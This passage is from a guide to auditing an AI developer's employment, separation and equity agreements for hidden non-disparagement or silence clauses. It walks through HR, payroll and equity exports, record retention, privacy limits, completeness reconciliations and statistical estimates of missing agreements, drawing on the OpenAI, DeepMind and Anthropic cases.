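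The contract the Post reviewed is good evidence that the version existed, and the colleagues' checks suggest it was not a special deal for one person. Neither establishes how common the version was, because employees who check their contracts and speak up are not a random sample. Establishing that would require a count of signed copies by version.

OpenAI asked people to promise silence when they left, whereas the DeepMind researchers had done so when they joined. An auditor who had studied only the OpenAI case might have searched only DeepMind's exit papers and missed the clause.

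### Is it enough to read the templates?

A company may object to handing over signed copies at all. They contain salaries and other personal details, reading them takes a long time and, the company may say, they only repeat the templates. That argument needs four premises:

1. The auditor has every template.
2. The auditor has every version that still binds someone.
3. People signed the standard text without changes.
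4. No other document alters what they signed.

Local forms and inherited contracts are the main reasons the auditor may not have every template. Lawyers at headquarters may not know every form that a foreign office uses, and differences in law give offices good reason to have their own. For example, Abdullahi explains in *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* that California does not enforce non-compete clauses, while the UK allows them if they are reasonable. A developer with staff in both places could have a restriction in its British contracts but not its Californian ones.

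Inherited contracts come from companies the developer has bought, whose staff may keep their old agreements, written by lawyers with no connection to the developer. The thirteen people from the start-up are an example, and their form would not be in the developer's own template library. The purchase papers are a good place to look for such contracts, because buyers often ask for a list of the seller's employment agreements.

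Even a complete set of current templates leaves out earlier versions, as the DeepMind dispute shows. This weakness is easier to fix than the others because a company can supply the missing versions if it has kept them.

People who negotiate may sign something other than the standard text. SandRidge Energy used a standard separation agreement that barred former employees from cooperating voluntarily with government agencies in complaints or investigations about the company. According to the SEC's 2016 order, as summarised in JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*, several employees and officers asked SandRidge to change the wording. If it agreed even once, at least one departing employee signed something different from the template. Negotiation can also produce harsher terms than the template, as in GQG's settlement with its former employee.

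A signed copy that matches its template may not contain all of a person's terms, because a side letter, which is a separate document, can change the terms for that person alone. Suppose a departing researcher signs the standard release, and a letter from an executive adds six months' pay on condition that the researcher does not discuss a cancelled safety test. Comparing the release with its template would reveal no difference. The auditor has to look for the letter, for instance by searching the e-signature system for documents that the company sent to only one person, or by asking executives which individual promises they made.

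The company's argument is still right about most people. With all four versions in the table, an auditor at the hypothetical developer would know the text of 2,582 of the 2,600 invention and confidentiality agreements (99.3%) without opening a signed copy. That might be enough to describe what a typical engineer signed, but it is a poor basis for saying that nobody has an unusual restriction, because the other 18 people are the most likely to have one.

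Signed copies can't replace the templates either, since the developer's 2,000 current staff have yet to sign a release.

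## Drawing the lists from HR, payroll and equity systems

Before counting who signed each version, the auditor needs a list of everyone who could have signed it, and no single company system contains one. At the hypothetical developer, the most important list is of the 600 people who have left. The auditor will use it to choose whose exit papers to read.

### What each system holds and omits

Most large employers have some form of the following eight systems. OpenAI's 2024 letter to departing staff named two, Workday for HR and Shareworks for equity.

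| System | What it usually holds | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| HR | Employee numbers, legal entities, jobs, start and end dates, reasons for leaving | People whom the company engaged through purchasing or another firm |
| Payroll | Everyone the company paid as an employee, with final pay and severance | Contractors who send invoices; the terms behind a payment |
| Recruitment | Candidates, including those who got no job; offer letters | Anything after the first day; people who came with an acquisition |
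| E-signature | Completed copies, with names and times of signing | Paper copies, unsigned policies, anything sent from an outside law firm's account |
| Contract management | Approved forms, negotiated agreements, names of approvers | Agreements that nobody uploaded |
| Equity administration | Grants, vesting, acceptance dates, holders | Staff without equity; often the text of the agreements |
| Legal matter files | Disputes, settlement agreements, letters to and from outside lawyers | Departures that involved no lawyer |
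| Accounts payable | Payments to contractors, staffing agencies and law firms; some settlement payments | Names of individual agency workers |

Payroll records tend to be reliable because people complain quickly when their pay doesn't arrive. An unusually large final payment may indicate a separation agreement that is missing from the HR system. Accounts payable records can indicate settlements, for example through a payment to a former employee's lawyer.

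### How a routine query can remove every leaver

Several HR systems return only current staff by default. HiBob's *People read API contract* states that a staff search in its HR system leaves out former employees, even if the auditor enters their email addresses, unless the request switches on the "showInactive" option. SAP says its SuccessFactors system, which is for larger companies, also returns only active users when a query has no filter. Washington University in St. Louis' *Person Worker Advanced Features* describes a university service that supplies only the current state of each record, so the university had to add separate queries for terminated and deleted workers.

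Suppose the auditor asks the hypothetical developer for "all employees" and an administrator runs the standard query. The export has 2,000 rows, which exactly matches the company's headcount, so the auditor accepts the file. But the developer has employed 2,600 people in the period. The file omits the 600 who left, or 23%, and only they could have signed a release on leaving.

Switching on the option to include former employees may not be enough, because in HiBob the account that runs the query also needs permission to see them. If the account lacks permission for a field, the system leaves that field out and still reports success. An auditor who reruns the query from a restricted account will get the same incomplete result and may take it as confirmation.

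Filters on other fields can remove leavers too. Workday's *Concept*, a 2026 help page on copying staff records into a survey product, explains that Workday deliberately clears some fields when employment ends. The page lists department and cost centre as fields to check, and warns that employee type may return no value after the termination date. An auditor who includes leavers but asks only for "regular employees in research" could therefore still lose them all. It is safer to export everyone, then narrow the list using each leaver's last department from the job history.

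Defaults also vary between tools that read the same system. Ping Identity's *Workday connector* describes software that retrieves every type of worker, including inactive ones, unless someone excludes them. The software's settings for contract data are off by default, so the auditor has to check the actual settings each time.

Searches for documents have similar problems. In *How to obtain all completed envelopes with a single API call*, a thread on DocuSign's forum, a user called optim developer (2024) asked how to list every completed envelope, DocuSign's term for a set of documents sent for signature. A DocuSign employee replied that a query with no parameters would return only the administrator's own envelopes, and that an administrator could see everyone's by running it once for each user. The user then reported getting other people's envelopes with an administrator account and a few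 parameters. The thread ends without resolving this, but an auditor can settle it for a particular company by checking whether the results include documents known to come from several senders.

### Extracting the list step by step

The procedure is much the same for every system:

1. Fix the period and the legal entities. For the hypothetical developer, these are 1 December 2021 to 30 November 2026, and the parent company, the British subsidiary and the start-up it bought in 2024.
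2. Write down the fields. A departure list needs at least the employee number, legal entity, country, team, start date, end date and reason for leaving.
3. Ask for people of every status, including inactive, rehired and deleted. SAP advises naming each status in the query instead of excluding the unwanted ones.
4. Watch an administrator run the query, or rerun it from an account with full read access.
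5. Keep the exact query, its settings, the time, the number of records and an untouched copy of the export.
6. Join the records from different systems by an identifier that doesn't change.

The period in the first step applies to departure dates. It shouldn't limit the dates of the documents collected, because someone who left in 2022 may have signed an invention and confidentiality agreement in 2018.

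Some exports show only a rehired person's latest period of employment. An engineer who signed a separation agreement in 2023 and came back in 2025 would look like a recent hire who had never left. The auditor should ask for one row per period of employment. The hypothetical developer has rehired nobody, so its 600 departures are 600 different people.

If an administrator runs the query in private and sends a spreadsheet, the auditor can't tell whether someone removed rows afterwards. Watching the query run takes about an hour and lets the auditor check that the file has as many rows as the screen showed. Keeping the query lets someone else rerun it and explain any difference in the results.

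Employee numbers are better than names or email addresses for matching people across the HR, payroll and equity lists. People change their names or spell them differently, and a company may close or reassign an email address when someone leaves. However, a contractor who becomes an employee may have two employee numbers. If a system has no employee numbers, the auditor can match on name and start date and check the doubtful cases by hand. People who appear in one system but not another help the auditor test whether the lists are complete.

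The developer's departure list is sorted by leaving date and uses codes, L-001 to L-600, in place of names. Three of its rows follow.

| Code | Legal entity | Started | Left | Recorded reason | Vested units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-001 | Parent company | 2 March 2020 | 17 December 2021 | Resigned | 2,100 |
| L-214 | British subsidiary | 3 October 2022 | 10 May 2024 | Resigned | 1,900 |
| L-600 | Parent company | 12 January 2026 | 27 November 2026 | Dismissed | 0 |

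The heading is "recorded reason" because a company may let someone resign to settle a dispute, and the HR system would then record an ordinary resignation. The last column comes from the equity administration system.

### Grants, plans and holders who have left

Equity systems may also filter out former staff. Carta, whose software many start-ups use to manage equity, treats a stakeholder as someone who holds an outstanding security, according to *Publicapiissuers Stakeholder*, part of a guide to equity data from the Open Cap Table Coalition, an industry group. A list of stakeholders may therefore omit leavers who hold nothing. Under a rule like OpenAI's old one on vested units, that could include everyone who refused to sign a release.

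The auditor should therefore start from a list of all grants, including cancelled ones, not a list of current holders. Carta's *Suite of New Equity Reports* lists several reports with similar names. "Options outstanding" covers only options that still exist, while "Equity plan granted" covers everything granted from the plan. The securities ledger covers every security on Carta. On Carta's European service, a share report shows former shareholders only if the person generating it included them, but the transaction history lists every registered share transaction.

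Searching for holders marked as former employees is less reliable. Pulley's *Uploading your cap table*, a guide from a competing equity service, lists a person's relationship to the company and termination date as recommended fields, so a company can leave them blank. Employee numbers may be missing too. If a company has entered them, the report described in Carta's *Run a Single Report to Aggregate Security-Level Details by Stakeholder* shows them with vested, unvested and forfeited holdings, which makes it easier to match the equity data to the HR list.

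The auditor next has to find out what each holder agreed to. According to the Open Cap Table Coalition's *Restricted Stock Unit*, Carta's record of a restricted stock unit (a promise of a share once it vests) has fields for the plan's name and the dates of board approval, acceptance, cancellation and termination. It has no field for the text of the grant agreement. In the coalition's own standard format, a basic acceptance record contains little more than a date and the grant's identifier. Such a record is evidence that someone accepted a grant on 10 December 2019, for example, but the auditor has to find the wording of the agreement elsewhere.

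Cake Equity's *How do I export my Cap Table from Carta?*, a guide for Carta customers switching to a rival service, notes that the main exports leave out signed documents, which the company must download separately. Companies that grant units in a limited liability company, as OpenAI did, may have an easier route. Naqvi's release note for Carta describes an export of such interests that lists the documents the company shared with each holder.

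Plan versions are also hard to identify from the data. The Open Cap Table Coalition's *Object* page on stock plans has no dedicated field for the form of grant agreement. A free-text comment in its sample record mentions a switch to a law firm's new form. The board approval date is optional, and the sample gives a "2021 Stock Incentive Plan" an approval date in 1983, which is presumably a placeholder but still a good reason to check such dates against board minutes.

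Board papers can also supply the missing text. A board normally approves a plan and each batch of grants at a meeting or by written consent, often with the plan, the form of agreement and a list of recipients attached. For a June 2023 grant, the auditor would look for the latest version of the plan the board had adopted by then, the form attached to that approval, and any later amendment that applies to existing grants. Some grants have no plan, according to the Open Cap Table Coalition's *Object* page on equity compensation. Their approvals may therefore be the only way to find their terms.

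The same page explains how to follow a grant after the company issues it. Each security has an identifier that later records of acceptance, transfer and cancellation must repeat. The identifier matters because the holder on record is whoever has legal title. If L-001 moved 2,100 units into a family trust, a search for L-001 among current holders might find nothing, although L-001 may still be bound by the promises in the grant agreement. The transfer papers may contain further promises by the trust.

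The current record of an equity award may not match what the holder originally received. Carta's *Correcting Issued Equity Awards Individually* explains that a correction takes effect from the original issue date, whereas an amendment applies from a chosen date. The auditor should get both the current entry and its history of changes from the equity system, because copies in other systems can hold less information. For instance, Deel's *List equity grant expense amortization records* describes accounting data copied from Shareworks in which each new reporting period overwrites the last.

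### People outside the main HR system

The developer's 2,600 people are all employees, so the auditor needs separate lists of contractors, agency workers and fellows, who may know just as much about a safety problem.

Accounts payable and purchasing records are the best source for contractors who work in their own name. For agency workers, these records usually show only the agency, so the auditor has to ask the agency for names or use the developer's records of building passes and computer accounts. Computer account records are especially useful at an AI developer, since anyone who worked on its models probably had a login. They also include people missing from payment records, such as unpaid visiting researchers.

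Some staff work full time for the developer but are legally employed by another firm, called an employer of record. Companies use these firms to hire in countries where they have no subsidiary. At Open Core Ventures, which starts software companies, founders first receive an indicative offer letter from the investor and later an official one through such a provider. An auditor who found the first letter might think the file was complete. These workers can also hold equity in the developer. Carta (2024) describes a connection that imports promised option grants from outside employment platforms into Carta's system, so the equity records may name people whom the HR system omits.

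Fellows spend a few months at a developer, often on a grant and sometimes through a university or charity. The host research team may keep the only list of fellows. They may be bound by an agreement with the developer, another with the organisation that pays them and a university's policy on inventions.

Exported lists can also omit the staff of acquired companies. Workday's help page gives an example of a filter that excludes workers from a newly acquired entity. An employer may have a good reason to use one, such as keeping those workers out of a staff survey until their records are in order, but later exports will omit them if nobody removes the filter. The start-up that the hypothetical developer acquired had its own HR and payroll systems, which the developer closed after moving the current staff across. The auditor should ask for the final exports from those systems and for the staff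 list in the purchase papers.

The auditor has to decide separately whether to cover people who left the start-up before the developer bought it. They never worked for the developer, but they may owe duties to a company it now owns. The departure list of 600 excludes them, so to draw a conclusion about them the auditor has to widen the population at the start and obtain another list.

### Whether old files survive

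A complete list of names doesn't guarantee that the documents still exist. *Preservation of records made or kept*, the US federal regulation on discrimination records in the eCFR, requires an employer to keep personnel records for only one year from the date it made them or took the related action, whichever is later. For someone it dismisses, the year runs from the dismissal. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer has to keep the relevant records until the case is over.

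The federal age-discrimination rule, as published by FindLaw, requires employers to keep basic payroll records for three years but personnel records generally for one. An employer could therefore lawfully destroy the documents a person signed while still keeping payroll records that show the person worked there.

California requires employers to keep personnel records longer, for at least three years after employment ends, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Public.Law's *Government Code section 12946* sets a minimum of four years for the personnel files of terminated employees, and longer once the employer has notice of a complaint. If the hypothetical developer keeps files for only four years, it could have deleted the papers of anyone who left before December 2022, including L-001, who left in December 2021. The auditor might still find the equity agreements,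 which another team keeps and may not treat as part of the personnel file.

British data protection law sets no fixed period for keeping employment records. *Collecting and keeping employment records*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells employers to keep workers' information only as long as they need it, and then to erase or anonymise it. Other laws may require employers to keep particular records for longer. The developer can't use the guidance to justify destroying agreements it still intends to enforce, because it still needs them. If it has deleted its only copy, it may struggle to prove what the leaver promised, but the leaver may not know that and may still keep quiet.

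Which documents survive often depends on software settings. According to Adobe's *Configure data governance to automatically delete completed agreements*, its e-signature service keeps agreements while the customer's account is active, unless the customer sets a rule to delete them between one day and 15 years after completion. Miami University's *Learn about retention settings and purge activities / DocuSign* describes a much shorter schedule than California's. The university removes signed documents from DocuSign after 120 days, cannot recover them, and expects staff to store them elsewhere. An auditor who found an empty DocuSign account there would need to check those other places before concluding that the documents were gone.

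Signed documents can also be deleted by accident. SAP's *Purged DocuSign Envelope being automatically deleted* explains that restarting a step in an older version of its onboarding software, perhaps only to correct an error, marks the signed envelope as discarded. A daily job then sends DocuSign a request to purge it. If the new hire signed a different version the second time, the first is lost from that system.

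An e-signature service may keep a record of an agreement after the agreement itself is deleted. Adobe's service can keep the log of who signed and when, and administrators can look up old deletion rules. In the DocuSign forum thread *Request for automated rolling purge based on template name* (edavis, 2026), a moderator explained that the retention setting deletes the documents inside an envelope but keeps the envelope's record. The auditor may then know that L-001 signed something on a particular day and can ask L-001 or the company's outside lawyers for a copy.

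Before doing anything else, the auditor should ask the company to suspend deletion. On Adobe's service, disabling a deletion rule saves the agreements still waiting to be deleted under it, but the administrator can't turn that rule back on. The company may therefore hesitate, and can export the agreements first if it prefers.

### What data protection law allows the auditor to see

Personnel files contain salaries, home addresses and sometimes medical details, so a company may refuse access on privacy grounds. Data protection law limits how the company can give access, but doesn't generally forbid an audit. UK law also protects people outside the payroll. The ICO's *About this guidance* uses "worker" for people in all employment relationships, including contractors and volunteers, and the guidance also covers former workers.

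Under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, the company needs a lawful basis for using the information. For a voluntary audit this would probably be legitimate interests, which requires the company to weigh the purpose of the audit against its effect on the people in the files. The company collected the records to employ people, so it also has to consider whether an audit is compatible with that purpose. Consent is often not a valid basis. The ICO warns that workers may feel unable to refuse their employer, in which case their consent isn't freely given. Asking for consent would also bias the sample if people with unusual agreements were more likely to refuse.

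The company must limit the information to what the audit needs. Including a separation agreement that mentions an illness or a trade union dispute requires extra justification because the law gives those subjects more protection.

California's privacy law has applied fully to employees' data since 2023. It requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, but does not have an equivalent of the British list of lawful bases. Fox Rothschild's *Information Commissioner's Office Issues Guidance on How to Keep Employment Records* (2024) recommends the British guidance to Californian employers and describes the two laws' retention requirements as the same. Because this is one law firm's short summary, an auditor working in both places should get advice on each law.

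Coded identifiers address much of the privacy concern. The company replaces each name with a code such as L-214 and keeps the key that links codes to names. It uses the same code in every system so that the auditor can still join the records. The auditor should watch the company create the codes, because anyone left out then will be missing from the rest of the audit. Checking a few randomly chosen codes against the names on the company's screen also helps. The company can black out addresses and bank details in the agreements, but it must leave visible the clauses, dates and any amounts that depend on the worker's silence.

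If documents are too sensitive to copy, the company can let the auditor read them under supervision, in a room or on a locked screen, and take notes on the clauses but leave out names. The software that compares versions can also run on the company's own computers, so that the documents don't have to leave the company. The supervisor will see which files the auditor reads, which could expose someone who has complained. If the auditor also reads some files chosen at random, it is harder to work out which ones are of interest.

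### How small groups reveal a person

Coded data is still personal data in UK law as long as someone can link it back to a person. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is under review after a 2025 change in the law, illustrates this with a table of six imaginary hospital patients. The table has no names, only age bands, areas and an illness, but four of the six patients have a unique combination. News reports might be enough to identify the youngest. The ICO also tells organisations to consider what friends and colleagues already know.

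Anyone in the developer's London office who remembers who left on 10 May 2024 can identify L-214. Giving only the month would make this harder if several people left that May, and giving only the year would make it harder still.

Larger groups don't always hide what each person signed. Suppose a published table showed that three people left the London research team in 2024 and that all three signed a promise not to criticise the company. Any reader who knew the three would know what each had signed, even without knowing which row belonged to whom. Removing the London figure wouldn't help if the table still gave a total of 20 such promises and 17 for the other offices, because readers could subtract.

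The auditor can merge offices or years until each group is large and mixed, and check that readers can't recover a hidden figure by subtraction. The detailed table can stay in the working papers under restricted access. Merging can hide an unusual clause that only one person signed, which may be the auditor's most important finding. The report can often describe such a clause without giving the office, team or date.

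## Testing whether anything is missing

A list is complete when nothing that belongs to the population is missing from it. Every row of the hypothetical developer's departure list could be accurate, including the one giving 10 May 2024 as the date L-214 left the British subsidiary, and the list could still lack a dozen people. The number of rows is a poor guide to completeness, because a list with 600 rows may include one person twice and omit another.

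The auditor can check the accuracy of any row by looking up the papers behind it. This won't reveal a missing person, who has no row, so the auditor needs a different kind of test for completeness.

### Why the direction of a test matters

Suppose the auditor picks 50 names from the departure list and finds exit papers for each. This is good evidence that those 50 people left, but it can't reveal anyone who left and isn't on the list. To find omissions, the auditor has to take names from an independent source and check whether they appear on the list.

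The IT team's record of staff accounts is one source for checking whether the staff lists are complete. The auditor picks 50 accounts from all those open at any time since December 2021. Each owner should be on the list of current staff or the list of leavers, and anyone on neither was probably omitted. The sample should include accounts that are still open, because if the HR system closes accounts automatically when people leave, someone who was never entered in it may still have a working login.

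Financial auditors choose the direction of a test in the same way. They check for invented sales by starting from the sales in a company's accounts and looking for matching deliveries. They check for omitted debts by starting from suppliers' invoices and looking for them in the accounts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether a test looks for overstatement or understatement. SAICA, the South African accountancy institute, also treats choosing the right source for a completeness test as a matter of relevance and discusses reliability separately.

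A source is independent for this purpose if the mistake that removed someone from the list would not also have removed them from the source. A payroll system that copies its names from the HR system every night fails this test, even if the payroll team works carefully.

### What auditing standards require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standards apply to audits of financial statements, so they don't bind someone auditing staff agreements, but they are a good benchmark. When auditors rely on information the company produced, the standard AS 1105 requires them to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over both. They must also judge whether the information is detailed enough.

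At the hypothetical developer, one control might be a payroll rule that blocks severance until someone uploads a signed agreement. If the auditor tests the rule and finds that nobody can override it, each severance payment should have an agreement on file. The rule would not cover agreements that involved no severance.

Under the standard, asking company staff is not enough by itself, and collecting more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality. When two sources conflict, the auditor has to do whatever work is needed to resolve the difference.

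The PCAOB amended the standard in 2024, and the changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. A new paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and then passed to the auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent this. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the regulator will not object if the auditor skips this testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. For a settlement agreement that an outside law firm emailed to the developer, the simplest test is to get another copy directly from the law firm and compare the two.

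The international equivalent is ISA 500. The New Zealand text, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 500* (2011), requires auditors to evaluate whether company-produced information is reliable enough, and to obtain evidence of its accuracy and completeness "as necessary in the circumstances". That leaves more to the auditor's judgement than the American wording. Its guidance adds that missing information can itself be evidence, such as when managers refuse to make a statement the auditor requested. An auditor of staff agreements could ask the general counsel to confirm in writing that the company has produced every version of its release. A refusal would be a good reason to look harder, although a signed confirmation would not prove that the set is complete.

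The international standard may change. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, and the board is taking comments until 15 December 2026. The target date for the final text is the fourth quarter of 2027, according to IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026).

### Five reconciliations

A reconciliation compares two records that ought to agree and explains any difference. The auditor can do five with the lists already collected.

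| Start from | Compare with | What a difference may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening staff, plus hires, minus departures | Closing staff | Hires or leavers missing from the export |
| Final pay | Departure list | Leavers whom the HR system omits |
| Severance payments | Separation agreements | Agreements on paper or with outside lawyers |
| People who hold or have held equity | Grants and their agreements | Missing grants |
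| Board approvals | Equity plans and grants | Missing plan versions, or grants outside any plan |

The first test checks that the opening headcount plus hires minus departures equals the closing headcount, here 300 + 2,300 − 600 = 2,000. If the departure list had only 588 names, the sum would be 2,012, and the auditor would know to look for twelve people. The opening and closing figures should come from payroll, because four figures from one HR system may agree even if that system is wrong.

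Two errors in the list can cancel out in the total. Suppose the list counts two British leavers twice and omits two American ones. The total is still 600, so the sum balances. But when the auditor repeats the sum for each legal entity, the British subsidiary has two more staff than it should and the parent company has two fewer. The 2024 amendments to the PCAOB standard stress this kind of detail, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024).

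Even the detailed sum can't reveal a person who joined and left within the five years and is missing from both the hires and the departures, because 300 + 2,299 − 599 is still 2,000. This could easily happen if someone stayed for three weeks and an administrator deleted their record, thinking it was a mistake.

Payroll should still have a final payment for that person, so the second reconciliation can find them. The developer's payroll has 603 payments marked as final. Three of these are corrections paid the following month, and the other 600 match the departure list.

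The records in the third reconciliation match less closely. The e-signature log shows 180 separation agreements, while payroll implies 150, the number of leavers who were paid more than their wages, unused holiday and any bonus they were owed. Only 135 people are on both lists. The auditor asks for the agreements of the 15 who received severance but don't appear in the log, since they may have signed on paper. Another 45 people signed electronically but received no severance through payroll. Some may have received something else, such as more time to exercise their options, and the company may have paid others through accounts payable.

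For equity, the auditor can check units as well as people. The units granted to a person should equal those they still hold plus those they have sold, transferred or lost. If a leaver kept 3,000 units and gave up 1,800, but the only grant on record is for 3,600, a grant of 1,200 is missing, and its agreement probably is too.

The last reconciliation starts from the board's minutes and written consents. If the board adopted an equity plan and amended it three times, there should be four versions of the text. If it approved grants for 140 people in June 2023 and the equity system lists only 137, the auditor should find out what happened to the other three. They may have declined their grants, or received them under individual agreements that another team keeps.

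### Estimating the agreements that both lists miss

The e-signature log and payroll together contain 195 separation agreements (180 plus 150, minus the 135 on both lists). There may be others on neither list. The auditor can estimate how many with a method ecologists use to count fish. The ecologists mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second.

| | Payroll implies an agreement | Payroll does not |
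|---|---|---|
| In the e-signature log | 135 | 45 |
| Not in the log | 15 | Unknown |

Of the 180 agreements in the log, 135 (75%) also appear in payroll. If payroll includes the same share of the agreements that aren't in the log, the 150 agreements in payroll are 75% of the true total, which must be 200. The formula is to multiply the sizes of the two lists and divide by the overlap: 180 × 150 / 135 = 200. The auditor has found 195 agreements across the two lists, so about five are missing. If the method's assumptions hold, the true total is probably no higher than about 205, allowing for chance.

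The main assumption is that being on one list makes an agreement neither more nor less likely to be on the other. At a company with disputes this is often false. Suppose the developer also made 30 agreements through an outside law firm, which used its own e-signature account and passed on the money, so that neither the log nor payroll recorded them. The true total is 230. But the auditor still finds 180 agreements on one list, 150 on the other and 135 on both, so she estimates a total of 200 and thinks five are missing when 35 are. The estimate would be the same if there were 300 such agreements.

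Two lists that miss documents for the same reason overlap more than independent lists would, because both tend to include the easy cases and omit the difficult ones. The large overlap makes each list look more thorough than it is, so the estimate is too low. But if the developer used paper mainly for people who received severance, the overlap would be unusually small and the estimate too high. For separation agreements, a shared omission is the more likely problem, so the auditor should treat 200 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

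The auditor can test the assumption with a third source, such as the legal matter files. If the two lists contain 195 of 200 agreements, nearly every agreement in those files should be on at least one list. Suppose the files hold 20 separation agreements and 12 are on neither list. The estimate of five missing agreements is then too low, and the auditor knows to look for more among disputed departures.

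Errors in the lists also affect the estimate. If the auditor failed to match five people because their names were spelled differently, the overlap would fall to 130 and the estimate would rise to about 208. If five of the 15 severance payments were actually late bonuses, the estimate would fall to about 193.

### Estimating the wording nobody has read

The auditor may also have missed some wordings. Suppose the auditor reads 200 documents drawn at random from the developer's 12,000 and, ignoring names and dates, finds four whose wording appears nowhere else in the sample. The Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the share of the remaining documents with unseen wording by dividing 4 by 200. The result is about 2%.

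Of the 200 documents, 196 have the same wording as at least one other. The remaining four don't, so each would have been new to someone who had read only the other 199. The next document drawn at random is in almost the same position, so it has about a 2% chance of being new.

Two percent of the 11,800 unread documents is about 236. These could all come from one forgotten template, or each could have its own negotiated clause. The auditor can use this method to estimate the share of documents with unseen wording, but not the number of templates.

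The estimate is also based on only four cases, so the true share could easily be 1% or 4%. If every wording had appeared more than once, the estimate would have been zero, but that would not prove that the auditor had seen everything.

The method assumes that every document had the same chance of selection and that the auditor grouped the wordings correctly. Drawing 40 people and reading five documents for each would violate the first assumption, since documents from one person's file tend to come from the same office and year. If the auditor mistakes a poor scan for a new wording, the estimate will rise.

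The result also applies only to documents in the files. An auditor could use software to group all 12,000 and apply the same formula to unfiled documents, but the answer would mean little because the filed documents are not a random sample of everything people signed.

### Public filings and court records

An estimate can show that documents are missing, but the auditor still has to find them. Sources outside the company help because the company's staff did not select them for the audit.

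Companies that sell shares to the public must file some of their contracts with the SEC. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock market listing, reached the SEC on 26 October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the 33 exhibits filed with it. They include equity plans and severance terms, but Rijo mentions no standard offer letter, confidentiality agreement or separation form. This is unsurprising because the rules focus on material contracts and the pay of senior people. A company may also black out immaterial details that it treats as confidential.

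The exhibits are still worth reading. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than its co-founders, which carry votes on a few matters and have no economic value. According to Rijo, employees lose these shares if they go to work for a competitor. They would lose only votes, but the exhibit that contains this condition is still a binding document.

The exhibits also include a list of subsidiaries, which the auditor can compare with the legal entities in the version register. Companies may omit minor subsidiaries from the list, so press reports can help find them. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) reported that Anthropic granted hundreds of thousands of options and stock units through its Dublin operation. An auditor would then ask whether the Irish grants had their own forms.

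Filings also have versions, so an auditor should check whether each amendment added or replaced any exhibits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), for example, came a week after the original.

An auditor can check staff numbers against a public source, even for private companies. American employers with a retirement plan generally file an annual return that gives the number of active participants and of former employees who still have benefits in the plan. Anthropic's *Form 5500* (2025) covers its plan for 2024. These figures won't equal the headcount, because they exclude foreign staff and anyone not eligible for the plan. But if the number of former participants rose by 150 in a year when the HR system showed 90 American departures, the auditor would want an explanation.

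Court records sometimes contain a complete signed agreement, because a company that sues a former employee for breaking a promise usually attaches it to the complaint. The auditor should search under the name of every subsidiary and every company the developer has bought. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because arbitration agreements keep many disputes out of court and judges may seal documents in the rest.

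### Leaks and copies from staff

The OpenAI exit terms became public through a leak. Willison (2024) quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement and reported that even acknowledging it existed would violate it. An auditor who surveyed former staff about such an agreement might get no useful answers, because those who had signed could not safely say so.

The auditor also has to consider whether a leaked document is genuine. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they have to do more work if there are signs that someone has altered one. Auditors usually ask the company for every version from the same period and look for one that matches the leaked copy.

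Outsiders can also assemble lists of people. After the leak, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* published an incomplete list of the company's former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed such agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. A list like this is a good source for a completeness test because the company had no part in making it, though it can't show who signed what. An auditor could build one from professional profiles and the author lists of research papers, then check whether each name appears on the departure list. Such a list will include well-known researchers more reliably than staff such as recruiters and office workers.

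The most direct source is a worker's own copy. In California, employers must give workers and job applicants, on request, a copy of any document they signed to get or keep a job. A company might argue that this does not cover a separation agreement, which ends a job. Current and former employees there can also request parts of their personnel records, which the employer normally has to provide within 30 days. Not every American state gives workers comparable rights. In the UK, people can ask any organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and it usually has a month to reply. It doesn't always have to supply whole documents, so the worker may receive only extracts.

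Asking for a copy can expose the person who asks. If someone who left two years ago asks for a copy of their separation agreement in the week an audit begins, the company can guess why. The copy may identify its owner even without a name, and sharing it may break a promise to keep it confidential. Laws that protect reports to a regulator don't necessarily protect someone who gives a document to a private auditor.

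The company can remove much of this risk by promising in writing, before the audit starts, that anyone may give the auditor any agreement without penalty. Without that promise, people should get legal advice before they share anything. The auditor should never show the company a worker's copy. If the copy is a 2022 version the auditor hadn't seen, the auditor can ask the company for every release used between 2021 and 2023, so that the request doesn't point to one person.

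### How Anthropic's non-disparagement terms came to light

In mid-2024, soon after the OpenAI leak, an online forum user wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The user cited private information they could not share. A current Anthropic employee replied that they had read their contract carefully and found nothing like this. Others pointed out that current staff would not yet have seen any exit papers, so the employee's contract could not disprove the claim.

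Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, then confirmed part of the account. He said the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said it would not enforce existing terms against people who raised safety concerns. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and the company regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this.

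A former employee who left in mid-2022 disputed the word "unclear". Their agreement had expressly forbidden them to discuss its existence or its terms, though Anthropic had since released them from it. McCandlish answered that Anthropic did not deny offering confidential agreements, and that everyone could now disclose having signed one, whatever its terms. The company would still honour its other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

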